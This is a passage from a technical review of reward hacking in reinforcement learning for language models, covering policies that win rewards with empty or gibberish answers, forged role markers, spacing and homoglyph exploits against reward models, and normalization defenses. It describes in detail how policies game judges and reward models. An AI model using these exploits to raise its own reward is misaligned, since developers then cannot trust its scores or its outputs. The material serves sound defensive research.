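In one seed, the policy wrote coherent mathematical solutions until step 149, and then its responses quickly became shorter. At step 167, on a problem whose reference answer was 120, the policy wrote "AuthProvider", a fragment of program code, more than 30 times. The judge returned YES, and its output included the statement "THE NUMBER IS 120". From step 169 onward, the policy produced empty strings, and the judge approved those too. Of the 216 wrong responses that earned a reward in this run, 200 were empty.

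Li and colleagues counted a run as collapsed if the judge approved at least 200 wrong responses, which happened with five of ten seeds on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K. On MATH, the mean was 655 wrong approvals per run, but the median was 168. In the worst GSM8K run, the judge approved 5,629 wrong responses out of 8,000. Across the 20 runs, 88% of the wrong approvals were for empty responses. A few hundred others were for responses that imitated the role markers or opening instructions of a chat.

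They counted an approval as wrong if the response contained neither the reference answer nor a number equal to it. This check can misclassify some real solutions, but not an empty string, so the main finding is secure.

A stronger policy relied on the exploit less. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the three runs on MATH had 96, 164 and 191 wrong approvals, and about 85% of the approved responses were correct. This policy could solve more of the problems, so empty answers could add less to its reward.

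Li and colleagues also tried General-Verifier as the reward, and all five runs collapsed. When a response was cut off or contained no answer, the verifier wrote an answer into its rationale and then approved the response. Huang and colleagues had earlier used the same verifier to train a policy that averaged 57.0% on mathematics benchmarks, against 55.0% with the rules alone. Their 7-billion-parameter policy probably finished its solutions more often, so the verifier had fewer missing answers to fill in.

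### Step-by-step rewards and responses without steps

Policies can also learn to give empty answers when the scorer has no reference solution. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues trained one on human judgments of individual steps in mathematics solutions and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models.

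The usual method credits each step with its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps:

credit for step t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_n.

In one of their training examples, the response had three steps that planned the solution and six that carried it out, some incorrectly. The planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps received negative credits. Training therefore made planning more likely and solving less likely, and the policy learned to plan without solving anything. Zhao and colleagues' policy similarly learned to introduce a thought process without providing one.

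Cheng and colleagues also observed some policies that wrote a single step and others that wrote none. Summing the step rewards could lead to this. For example, if most steps in a typical attempt have negative rewards and the total is below zero, a response with no steps scores higher because its total is zero. A process reward model may also give a high score to an irrelevant or empty response directly.

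The main remedy was to score a response by its worst step instead of by the sum of its step scores. Summing made training collapse almost from the start. Policies trained with the minimum score performed about as well as those trained on checked final answers, in about 30% as many training steps. Training still sometimes collapsed when a rule-based verifier accepted long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and these responses could ruin a policy within five updates.

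### Newer judges and the limits of the evidence

Li and colleagues ran the most direct retest of the ten nearly empty answers, using them as a baseline for their automated search. The table gives the share of questions on which at least one of the ten worked, so the rates are higher than they would be for the blank answer alone.

| Judge | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Multi-subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
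| Qwen3-4B | 87.3% | 89.3% | 97.9% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 81.8% | 82.9% | 98.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.6% | 60.7% | 92.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.7% | 68.0% | 98.7% | 45.6% |

The weakness persisted in the next generation of open models, though Llama improved on the hardest problems. The older LLaMA3-70B accepted a blank answer alone on 95.1% of AIME questions, while all ten answers together succeeded against Llama-3.3-70B on 32.7%.

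The two papers report conflicting results for the specialized judges. Li and colleagues found that the same ten answers almost never fooled General-Verifier or Omni-Judge, with rates below 0.4% on every benchmark. Zhao and colleagues measured rates of 66.8% and 49.4%, respectively, on MATH for the blank answer alone. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues generally read a judge's verdict from the first token of its output, while General-Verifier outputs its reasoning before its verdict. General-Verifier also collapsed in all five of their own training runs, which suggests that its low rate is misleading. A test of a judge should use the same prompt and the same way of extracting the verdict as the training run that will use the judge.

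Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, including the three on judges and verifiers discussed here. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can trigger at will may stop or destroy its progress. Once a policy has tried a blank answer, repeating it is about as easy a way to trigger an error as there could be. The false positive rates in this section therefore measure how much a policy could gain, but can't show whether it will gain anything.

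Gupta and Joshi also note that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and several central results depend on one run or one pairing of policy and judge. Every policy in this section was a Qwen2.5 model, and most tasks were mathematical. Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues have since retrained judges to reject nearly empty answers, but the weakness still matters where developers use a general-purpose model as the judge without such training.

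There appears to be no published test of blank answers on the strongest judge models of late 2026. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet are all from 2024 or 2025. The low rates at which o1 accepted blanks on three of the five benchmarks suggest that newer models could do much better, but Claude 4 Sonnet, the newest of the three, accepted more blanks on MATH and AIME than either of the others.

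## When reinforcement learning can reach a spacing exploit

The policies that learned to give blank answers had an exploit that was easy to find, because any language model can stop early by accident, and an accepted non-answer raised the reward from 0 to 1. A model is much less likely to put triple spaces between all the words of an answer by accident, and the Skywork reward model only sometimes gives such an answer a higher reward. There appears to be no published case of a policy that learned to write triple spaces.

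To learn this exploit, a policy has to write the extra spaces at least occasionally, and they have to raise its reward by more than the KL penalty for writing them. Simple arithmetic shows how demanding these conditions are, using illustrative probabilities and penalties because nobody seems to have measured them for triple spaces.

### Waiting for the first triple-spaced answer

Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers that the policy samples, so a bonus for triple spaces has no effect until the policy samples a triple-spaced answer. Wang and colleagues found none in the baseline answers they checked, but the true rate could be anywhere from fairly low to practically zero. Finding none in 3,000 answers, for example, would only show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,000.

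Suppose the policy triple-spaces one answer in a million and each training step uses 512 answers. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used the same number of answers per step to attack the same Skywork model. The first triple-spaced answer then appears after about 2,000 steps on average (1,000,000 / 512). The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| Assumed share of triple-spaced answers | Average wait for the first one | Chance of at least one in 1,500 steps |
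|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 steps | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 steps | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,953 steps | 54% |
| 1 in 100 million | 195,313 steps | 0.8% |

The first triple-spaced answer may not change the policy much. The trainer compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same question, and scores also vary with content. Suppose content gives the scores a standard deviation of 2, and triple spacing adds 0.41. In a group of eight, the triple-spaced answer has about a 58% chance of scoring above the average of the other seven, compared with 50% without the bonus. In the other 42% of cases, training makes triple spacing less likely.

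The policy therefore needs many examples, and it gets them slowly while triple spacing is rare. If a single adjustable number controlled the log-odds of triple spacing, the simplest policy-gradient method would change it on average by

learning rate × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

at each step, where p is the current probability of triple spacing. At one in a million, this push is about 10,000 times weaker than at one in 100. A real network has no such separate number, so p can also rise or fall because of what the policy learns about other text.

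A policy could reach triple spacing more easily in small steps, if a single extra space raised the score a little. Some people put two spaces after a full stop, and a language model has probably seen a lot of text written that way. The triple-space tests altered whole answers, so they don't show whether smaller changes also raise the score.

Whether a policy learns the exploit also depends on the training questions. The Skywork model's average gap for triple spaces is close to zero across Wang and colleagues' 20 topics, so a policy that triple-spaced everything would gain almost nothing on a broad mix of questions. It would have to learn to use triple spaces for political opinions but not for emails. A policy trained only on political questions wouldn't need to learn that distinction.

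### What the KL penalty costs

For a given piece of text, the KL penalty is

β × ln(new probability / starting probability).

Suppose the starting model gives a triple space a probability of 0.0001 at some point in an answer, and the trained policy always writes one there. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is ln(1 / 0.0001), or about 9.2 nats. With β at 0.05, one use reduces the reward by 0.46. That is more than the gain of 0.41 in one round of Wang and colleagues' search, but much less than the gain of 1.27 they measured with one of the rewriters on their final test questions.

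A penalty of 0.46 doesn't rule out the exploit even if the gain is only 0.41, because the penalty per use is smaller when the policy uses the triple space only some of the time. Under the formula for the optimal policy, a gain of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the triple space by e^(0.41 / 0.05), or about 3,600. This raises its probability from 0.01% to about 27%, where the penalty per use is about 0.39, just under the gain.

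This example favors the exploit by assuming that a single triple space earns the full 0.41, a gain Wang and colleagues measured for answers with triple spaces throughout. An answer of 100 words has 99 gaps between words. If the triple space in each gap carried a penalty of 9.2 nats, the total would be 912 nats, or 45.6 of reward. They measured no reward difference close to that size.

But later triple spaces in the same answer probably add much less to the penalty than the first, because language models tend to continue patterns. If the starting model gives the second triple space a probability of 5% and each of the remaining 97 a probability of 95%, the total penalty is only 17.2 nats, or 0.86 of reward, and more than half of it comes from the first triple space. Under these assumptions, the penalty would outweigh a reward gain of 0.41 but not one of 1.27.

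The same arithmetic helps explain why a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, did not protect Zhao and colleagues' training run. Even if the starting model had given a bare "Thought Process:" a probability of only one in a million, writing it every time would have incurred a penalty of 0.14, while the reward for an accepted answer was 1.

Many current training runs use no KL penalty. In those runs, whether the policy learns a spacing exploit depends only on how often it samples the exploit and how much the exploit raises the reward.

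### What re-encoding removes

Extra spaces survive when software decodes the policy's answer into text and the reward model's tokenizer encodes it again, but the policy's token boundaries don't. An answer with three spaces in a row therefore gets the same score whether the policy wrote them as one token or three. If the run has a KL penalty, it discourages the less usual division.

Developers can lose this protection without noticing. For example, if a length penalty counts the policy's own tokens, the policy can reduce the penalty by splitting the same text into fewer tokens.

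Some token sequences can't be recovered once they are decoded to text. In a byte-level vocabulary, a token can hold only part of a character's bytes. If the neighboring tokens don't supply the rest, the decoder usually inserts a replacement symbol, and the reward model receives that symbol instead of the original bytes. A search over token IDs can therefore find high-scoring sequences that no written answer could reproduce.

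### A search that starts in gibberish

Zhang and colleagues' attack shows how much reward a policy could gain from meaningless text if it got past the sampling problem. They call the method TOMPA, short for Token Mapping Perturbation Attack. It works as follows:

1. A language model, the attack policy, receives an ordinary question and writes an answer of up to 2,048 tokens.
2. A fixed mapping replaces every token number in the answer.
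3. Software decodes the result into text, the reward model's tokenizer encodes the text, and the reward model scores it as an answer to the question.
4. The trainer updates the attack policy on that score alone. Each step uses 64 questions with eight answers each, and there is no KL penalty.

One mapping, the identity mapping, keeps the token numbers but looks them up in another model's vocabulary. For example, Zhang and colleagues used a Llama policy to attack a reward model built from Qwen. Token 3838 is "What" in Qwen2.5, but the same number usually stands for something else in another family's vocabulary, so a fluent sentence becomes a jumble. The other mapping, for a policy and a reward model with the same vocabulary, shuffles the vocabulary once at random and keeps that order throughout.

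The table gives the average scores from two Skywork-V2 reward models. The one built from Llama is the model with the triple-space bias.

| Answers | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers from GPT-5 | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| TOMPA, identity mapping | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | +14.81 |

The Llama-based reward model scored 97.6% of the answers with the identity mapping, and all of those with the shuffled vocabulary, higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question. These answers contained fragments of several languages, repeated strings and program code. Random tokens almost never scored higher than GPT-5's answers, so a reward model that overrates a few specific patterns can still give most gibberish low scores.

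The paper's first version, from April 2026, described the search as working directly in token space and fed the random tokens to the reward model as IDs. It was therefore unclear whether the high scores would survive in a pipeline that passes on only text. The November version, which has a new title and also covers the shuffled vocabulary, describes the mapped answers as text that the reward model's tokenizer encodes before scoring. The average for the identity mapping against the Llama-based model is +33.64 in both versions, so token boundaries alone can't explain the current results.

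These results still don't show that ordinary training would find such strings, because the mapping does the hardest part of the search. An ordinary policy starts out writing fluent text and would almost never write these strings. TOMPA's policy also starts out writing fluent text, but the mapping turns all of it into gibberish, so every sample is text that an ordinary policy would rarely produce.

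The mapping also removes fluent answers from the comparison. With the shuffled vocabulary, the attack on the Llama-based model started at an average reward of −18.15. If an ordinary policy wrote one answer that bad, the seven normal answers to the same question would score higher, and training would make the gibberish less likely. In TOMPA, all eight answers are gibberish, so training favors the least bad one and the policy can improve from there. With the identity mapping, the average reward rose slowly for about 500 steps and then quickly.

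An ordinary policy that stumbled on a short stretch of such text would also probably score lower than it would with a normal answer. When Zhang and colleagues cut their finished answers short, most of the reward disappeared. For the Llama-based model, the score was low or negative below 1,024 tokens, around +7 at 1,792, and above +30 only near the full 2,048.

A KL penalty would be another obstacle. The shuffled-vocabulary answers scored 26.3 points above GPT-5's. With β at 0.05, that gain would offset a divergence of 526 nats, or about 0.26 per token in an answer of 2,048 tokens. For the penalty not to exceed the gain, the starting model would have to give each token a probability of at least about 77% on average (as a geometric mean). Highly repetitive text can be that predictable once it starts repeating, but its opening tokens would add a large penalty.

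### Ordinary training and a guided search

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, come closer to an ordinary training run, because their attack policy writes its own text with no mapping. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to guide the search. If the target model's score for an answer exceeds the starting model's average on that question, the policy's reward is

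target model's score − λ × second model's score,

with λ between 8 and 12 in their experiments. Otherwise the policy gets a much lower reward. It therefore has to find answers that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes, on the theory that at least one of the two models is wrong about such an answer.

The baseline for this search was ordinary training, deliberately run for three times as many steps as gave the best results. An attack counted as successful if the target scored the policy's answer above another answer and a separate evaluator did not. In a synthetic test, where another reward model was the evaluator, Adv-RM succeeded on 100% of the test questions and ordinary training on 7.59%. The overtrained policies mostly wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

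The next table gives the success rates when people judged 50 examples per method.

| Target reward model | Ordinary training, run too long | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% |

The guided search found a different weakness in each model. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question, and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model tolerated gibberish in the middle of a long answer. The 340-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers without punctuation. This last weakness is the closest to a spacing exploit, because the answers keep their words but lack marks that help the reader.

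All of these weaknesses were present during the ordinary training runs, but most of the time the runs didn't exploit them in a way people objected to. Ordinary training still had a failure rate of roughly one in five, and the runs lasted only 240 steps. A longer run would give a policy more chances to exploit them. The comparison also depends on the guidance from the second reward model. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two reward models equal weight in the synthetic setting, the success rate under a stricter standard fell from 92.91% to 16.41%.

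An exploit that resembles normal writing is much easier to reach. *Reward Under Attack* tested leading process reward models and found that rewording a correct mathematical solution barely changed their grades, but that they often missed errors in the reasoning. Policies trained on these grades reached nearly perfect scores while getting less than 4% of the mathematics right. Language models can write text that sounds like careful reasoning from the start, so no one had to show these policies how to do it.

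### Narrow no-break spaces in OpenAI's models

Unusual spaces have turned up in the output of deployed models. The best-known case involves the narrow no-break space (Unicode U+202F; the ordinary space is U+0020). Typesetters use it between numbers and units, for example, and before some punctuation marks in French.

In 2025, the company Rumi Technologies found these characters in text from OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, particularly in longer texts such as essays. Rumi did not find them in text from the older GPT-4o. According to *Unseen Marks*, a commentary by the technology analysis firm Aragon Research, people suspected the characters were a hidden watermark to identify the text as AI-written. OpenAI told Rumi that they were not a watermark but "a quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning". They would have made a weak watermark, because find-and-replace removes them.

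This statement is only available second-hand. OpenAI does say in its announcement of the two models that it used large-scale reinforcement learning to develop o3, but the same is true of many models that don't write narrow spaces.

The characters later also appeared in GPT-5's output. On OpenAI's community forum, a user named Patrik reported them in headings, table headers and sometimes ordinary prose. In some Mac apps, the spaces appeared about a fifth as wide as normal, which made the text hard to read. Another user avoided the problem by telling the model not to use the character. Some users guessed that the training data had been contaminated, but nobody from OpenAI confirmed this in the thread.

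The narrow space would have been far easier for a policy to find than triple spacing. Patrik identifies it as token 35971 in OpenAI's tokenizer, so the policy can write it with a single token. The training data must also have contained it in carefully typeset text, where it is correct. A starting model could plausibly write it often enough for training to affect its use.

No published evidence shows that any of OpenAI's rewards favored narrow spaces, and the phrase "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning" doesn't establish whether one did. A reward model might have scored answers with narrow spaces higher, or favored careful typography in general. It may also be that no reward responded to the spaces at all. Reinforcement learning usually credits every token of a successful answer, including those that had nothing to do with its success. If the policy happened to use narrow spaces in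 many correct solutions, training could have made them more common by chance.

The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't settle the question either, because o3 and o4-mini differ from that model in more than their reinforcement learning. OpenAI could test for a reward effect directly by taking answers from the training run, replacing the narrow spaces with ordinary ones, and scoring both versions with the rewards it used at the time. It could also check at which stage of training the characters became common. Outsiders can't run these checks without those rewards and the intermediate models.

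### A habit that OpenAI traced to a reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) provides this kind of evidence for a different habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more and "gremlin" 52% more, often in metaphors. The habit got stronger in GPT-5.4.

OpenAI first noticed that the words clustered in responses from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". By these figures, the average Nerdy response mentioned "goblin" about 78 times as often as the average response elsewhere.

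The company then compared answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers with these words. This shows that the policy could earn more reward by writing about goblins. Similar evidence is still missing for the narrow spaces.

The evidence is somewhat weaker than Wang and colleagues' edited pairs, because answers that mention goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. The reward could have responded to that playfulness, and training would still have made the policy use creature words more often.

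Goblin mentions also became more common in answers where this reward didn't apply. During training, the share of answers with creature words rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's answers as examples for further training, so a habit in those answers becomes more common. It found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

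OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored the creatures and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and still had the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to Codex, its coding agent.

A spacing habit could spread through reused answers in the same way, and people would be less likely to notice it. OpenAI began its investigation because users and employees kept seeing goblins. But a narrow no-break space often looks like an ordinary space, so someone has to check the character codes to find it.

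## Cleaning the text before it is scored

A short program can find and replace every narrow no-break space in a text. Developers could therefore normalize each answer (rewrite it into a standard form) before the reward model scores it. This takes several operations, because each one removes only some kinds of odd character. Some of these operations also change the meaning of correct answers.

### One sentence through five operations

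Suppose the sentence "Add 1 cup of fresh water" contains four changes: three spaces after "Add", a narrow no-break space (U+202F) after "1", a Cyrillic "е" in "fresh" and a zero-width space (U+200B) inside "water". In the table, ␣ is an ordinary space, [N] the narrow no-break space, [C] the Cyrillic letter and [Z] the zero-width space. Each operation starts from the result in the row above.

| Operation | Result | What changed |
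|---|---|---|
| None | Add␣␣␣1[N]cup␣of␣fr[C]sh␣wa[Z]ter | |
| NFC | Add␣␣␣1[N]cup␣of␣fr[C]sh␣wa[Z]ter | Nothing |
| NFKC | Add␣␣␣1␣cup␣of␣fr[C]sh␣wa[Z]ter | The narrow space became an ordinary one |
| Removing zero-width characters | Add␣␣␣1␣cup␣of␣fr[C]sh␣water | The zero-width space is gone |
| Merging spaces | Add␣1␣cup␣of␣fr[C]sh␣water | Three spaces became one |
| Mapping look-alikes | Add␣1␣cup␣of␣fresh␣water | The Cyrillic letter became a Latin "e" |

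The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines four standard forms, including NFC and NFKC. NFC unifies different ways of storing the same character, such as "Ç" as a single code point or as "C" followed by a combining cedilla. NFKC also replaces some characters with related ones that may look or behave differently, such as a no-break space with an ordinary space, or the ligature "ﬁ" with "f" and "i". Neither form changes text made up only of ASCII characters, which include the ordinary space, so neither can shorten a triple space.

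Neither form changes the Cyrillic "е", because Unicode treats it as a separate letter from the Latin one. *Stringalign* (2026), which describes a tool for evaluating automatic transcription, notes that normalization can't merge such look-alikes. NFKC does convert full-width and mathematical bold letters to plain ones, so it would undo two of the three kinds of look-alike text that Huang and colleagues used against verifiers. It doesn't convert the third kind, small capitals.

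Repeated spaces should be merged after the steps that delete characters or turn them into spaces. If a zero-width space sits between two ordinary spaces, merging first does nothing, and removing the zero-width space afterwards leaves a double space.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) defines a test for whether two strings look alike enough to be confused. The test splits accented letters into a letter and an accent, deletes characters that are normally invisible, replaces each remaining character with a representative of its look-alike group, and splits accents again. Two strings are confusable if they produce the same result, called a skeleton. For example, software can use this test to detect that "pаypаl", written with two Cyrillic letters, imitates "paypal".

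A skeleton is meant for comparison, and the Unicode Consortium likens it to a hashcode rather than text for display. In one of its examples, the digit 1 becomes the letter "l". If a reward model were given skeletons, the input in the example above would become "Add l cup", and many correct arithmetic answers would look wrong.

A safer method is to replace look-alike letters only in words that mix alphabets, such as "frеsh". This leaves ordinary Russian words alone, but it misses a word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, such as "ѕсоре" for "scope". Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike would catch that word but would also corrupt real Russian text.

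### What cleaning can damage

Merging spaces can break a Python program, because Python uses indentation to show which lines belong together. A line inside a loop might start with four spaces, and a line inside an if statement in that loop might start with eight. After merging, both start with one space, and Python reports an error. The reward model would then score a broken program instead of the one the policy wrote.

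Cleaning whitespace also affects Markdown, the plain-text formatting that chatbots commonly use, because two spaces at the end of a line create a line break and indentation places one list inside another. If the software merges line breaks into spaces as well, it destroys paragraphs, lists and tables. Merging extra spaces between words doesn't normally change what the reader of a formatted answer sees, because web browsers display a run of ordinary spaces as one.

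Some zero-width characters are part of correct spelling. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names" without it. In Sinhala, the name of Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner to display correctly. Many emoji use the same joiner, and removing it from the emoji of a woman at a computer leaves two separate emoji, a woman and a laptop.

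NFKC is the riskiest operation for mathematics. It turns x² into x2 and 2⁵, which is 32, into 25. The mixed number 1¼ becomes 11⁄4, or eleven quarters. A verifier that takes the last number in an answer could then accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. For example, if the reference answer is 25, it could reward a policy for writing 2⁵. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares it to converting text to capitals, which is useful for some comparisons but loses information.

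Normalization can also create role markers that weren't in the text before. To stop an answer from forging the reserved role markers of a chat template, developers can replace the characters of a forged marker with full-width look-alikes, but NFKC would turn them back into the originals. Some policies in Li and colleagues' experiments earned rewards with imitation role markers, so the risk isn't only theoretical. Developers who use both steps should normalize the text before replacing the markers.

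*Nameless Tokenization* (2026) leaves the text unchanged and encodes message content so that it can never produce a reserved token number. The test used 16,415 variations of control strings, including ones with inserted whitespace, zero-width characters, full-width letters and all four Unicode normalization forms. With no defense, 27.3% of them produced a reserved token. Encoding content this way and filtering for the known strings both blocked all of them, but the filters altered the content. The tokenizer-level method protects only against forged reserved tokens, so a triple space would still reach the reward model.

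### Choosing operations by content type

Developers should apply a cleaning operation to a type of answer only if no correct answer of that type depends on the difference the operation erases. The table applies this rule to common types of answer.

| Content | Reasonable operations | What to leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| English prose | NFC; replacing special spaces with ordinary ones; removing zero-width characters outside emoji; merging spaces between words; mapping look-alikes in words that mix alphabets | Line breaks |
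| Prose in other languages | NFC; merging spaces between words; removing zero-width characters that the language doesn't use | Accents, required joiners, words in other alphabets |
| Mathematics | NFC; the same treatment of spaces as in prose | Superscripts, fractions and special mathematical letters, so no NFKC |
| Program code | None; software can report invisible characters instead of deleting them | Indentation and quoted strings |
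| Markdown | The rules above, applied separately to prose, formulas and code blocks | Indentation, blank lines, and double spaces at the end of a line |

English prose doesn't need NFKC either. Replacing a short list of special spaces handles U+202F without changing superscripts, which also appear in prose about areas or chemical formulas.

### Measured gains and costs in a text detector

Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, measured how much cleaning helps a model that detects AI-written English. Their cleaning software replaces look-alike characters, straightens quotation marks, strips accents, deletes all invisible formatting characters and merges whitespace.

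They tested the detector on RAID, a benchmark that includes texts and altered versions of them, and varied whether they cleaned the training data, the test data or both. The table shows the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones.

| Training data | Text at scoring time | Unaltered texts | Homoglyphs | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
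| Cleaned | Not cleaned | 95.3% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Not cleaned | Not cleaned | 97.2% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Not cleaned | Cleaned | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

Cleaning at scoring time eliminated the effect of both alterations and reduced performance on unaltered texts by at most 0.2 points. The last two rows come from the same trained model, so random differences between training runs can't explain the gain. On two other collections of texts without odd characters, cleaning made no measurable difference.

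Cleaning the training data was harmful because it removed examples that could have taught the detector to handle altered text. It stripped out homoglyphs, zero-width spaces and extra whitespace, which turned the altered texts into exact copies of the originals. The software then deleted the copies, removing 35.4% of the RAID training examples.

These results support cleaning as a defense against homoglyphs and zero-width characters, but they provide little evidence about whether it helps with triple spaces. Mady and colleagues found that RAID's whitespace alterations barely affected the detector even without cleaning, so cleaning could hardly improve its performance. All the texts were in English, where stripping accents does little harm.

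A reward model would need a somewhat different test. If two answers differ only in ways that cleaning removes, the reward model receives identical text and gives both the same reward, at least when scoring involves no randomness, so this needs no experiment. But cleaning might make the reward model worse at ranking ordinary answers. Developers could check this by running a standard benchmark with and without cleaning, separately for prose, code and mathematics.

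### What the policy learns when the scorer sees only cleaned text

Let y be the policy's answer, N(y) the cleaned version and r the reward model. The policy's reward is then

reward = r(N(y)).

If y is a normal answer and y′ is the same answer with triple spaces, cleaning turns both into the same text, N(y) = N(y′), so they get the same reward and the policy has no incentive to add or avoid the extra spaces. In the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, a reward gap of zero multiplies the odds of y′ relative to y by e^0 = 1, so the odds remain the same as in the starting model.

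Even when the text is cleaned before scoring, the policy's probability of producing unusual spaces can drift, because training also reinforces those that happen to appear in successful answers. If unusual spacing is unrelated to quality, this effect should average out over many answers, but without a KL penalty nothing pulls the policy back after a run of successful answers that happen to contain such spaces. If the narrow no-break spaces in OpenAI's models spread by chance, cleaning the scorer's input would not have prevented it.

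Cleaning also hides real defects from the scorer, because the reward is computed on the cleaned text N(y) while the user receives the original y. An answer full of Cyrillic look-alikes would earn the full reward, but a user who copied a command from it into a terminal would get an error.

### Cleaning the output, penalizing differences or rejecting answers

Developers can close this gap by also delivering N(y) to the user. The scorer and the user then receive the same text, and the policy's tendencies matter less. However, any damage from cleaning now reaches the user, so a mistake that would have slightly distorted a Python program's score breaks the program. The policy may also keep producing odd characters, which will reappear wherever someone runs the model without the cleaning software.

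Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, which makes cleaning the text harder. The software has to clean the text in pieces, and a triple space might be split between two of them. Unicode normalization has the same problem. The Unicode Consortium points out that joining two normalized strings doesn't always give a normalized string. If one piece ends with "a" and the next begins with a separate accent, NFC has to combine them across the boundary. The software can solve this by holding back the last few characters of each piece.

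A penalty changes the policy instead of the output:

reward = r(N(y)) − c · d(y, N(y)),

where d measures how much cleaning changed the answer and c sets the price. The penalty can be small, because the cleaned score already contains no bonus for odd spacing. If the developers scored the raw text, they would need a penalty larger than the bonus, which was as high as 1.27 for triple spaces in political answers. With cleaned text and β at 0.05, a penalty of only 0.1 multiplies the odds of the odd version by e^(−0.1 / 0.05), or about 0.14.

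Capping d is sensible. A triple-spaced answer of 100 words contains 198 surplus spaces, and a penalty of 0.1 per space would subtract 19.8 from the reward and outweigh everything else in it. The penalty also needs a more cautious version of N than the one the scorer uses. If N includes NFKC, for example, the policy is penalized for every superscript and may stop using them.

Rejecting any answer that differs from its cleaned version is simpler, and no other quality of the answer can outweigh the rejection. But a correct solution would then lose its whole reward over one stray double space. If all the answers to a question contain one, they all get the same score and the policy learns nothing from that question. Developers also have to choose the rejection score carefully. Zero is the lowest score from most verifiers, but in a preference reward model it may be higher than the scores of many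 normal answers.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of security weaknesses in systems built on language models, recommends comparing the text before and after normalization, raising an alert when control or formatting characters have disappeared, and logging what the software removed. A training team could notice from such a log that a policy has started to write narrow spaces, even if the team doesn't penalize them.

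Another test that takes little compute is to measure the average number of characters per token, which *Broken-Token* (2025) uses to detect prompts disguised with ciphers or unusual encodings. Tokenizers split such text into many short tokens, so the average falls. In an answer made up of common five-letter words, each word and its leading space form one token of six characters. If three spaces separate the words, each word and its spaces take about two tokens for eight characters, so the average drops from six to four. A drop this large would be noticeable in English prose, but code and other languages can have low averages for legitimate reasons. One zero-width space in a long answer would hardly change the average.

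Scoring the cleaned text and adding a small, capped penalty is probably best for most training runs. Rejection makes sense for characters with no legitimate use in the type of answer being scored, such as a zero-width space inside an English word.

### Training on many divisions into tokens

Instead of cleaning the text, developers can make the scorer less dependent on how the tokenizer divides it. The idea comes from machine translation, where subword regularization (2018) trains a model on several possible divisions of the same sentence. BPE-dropout (2020) produces these divisions by randomly skipping some of the merges in byte-pair encoding.

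Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested newer versions of this approach. One existing method, StochasTok, repeatedly picks a token and splits it in two, so it can't produce every division. For example, it can't split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" unless "revol" or "volution" is a token, because it would have to produce one of them first. The team's own method, Uniform-K, chooses with equal probability among all divisions with a given number of splits.

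They fine-tuned a Llama model with about one billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy was 94.0% with the canonical tokenization and 29.8 points lower when the text was divided into tokens at random. After fine-tuning with Uniform-K at a medium setting, its accuracy was 96.2% and dropped by only 0.6 points with random divisions. When they searched for the most damaging division of each question, accuracy fell to 6.1% for the ordinarily fine-tuned model and 69.6% for the Uniform-K model.

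This is a much better result than Ghosh and Jyothi got from similar fine-tuning on science questions, where the relative loss hardly changed. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since questions about letters depend directly on how words are split.

The method had larger drawbacks when Steger and colleagues used it from the start of training. They trained a 50-million-parameter model on randomly divided text and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On normally tokenized text, perplexity rose from 29.8 to 53.1. On the TokSuite questions, the model got better at keyboard errors (29% to 41%) but worse at contractions (59% to 41%), and its overall accuracy fell slightly.

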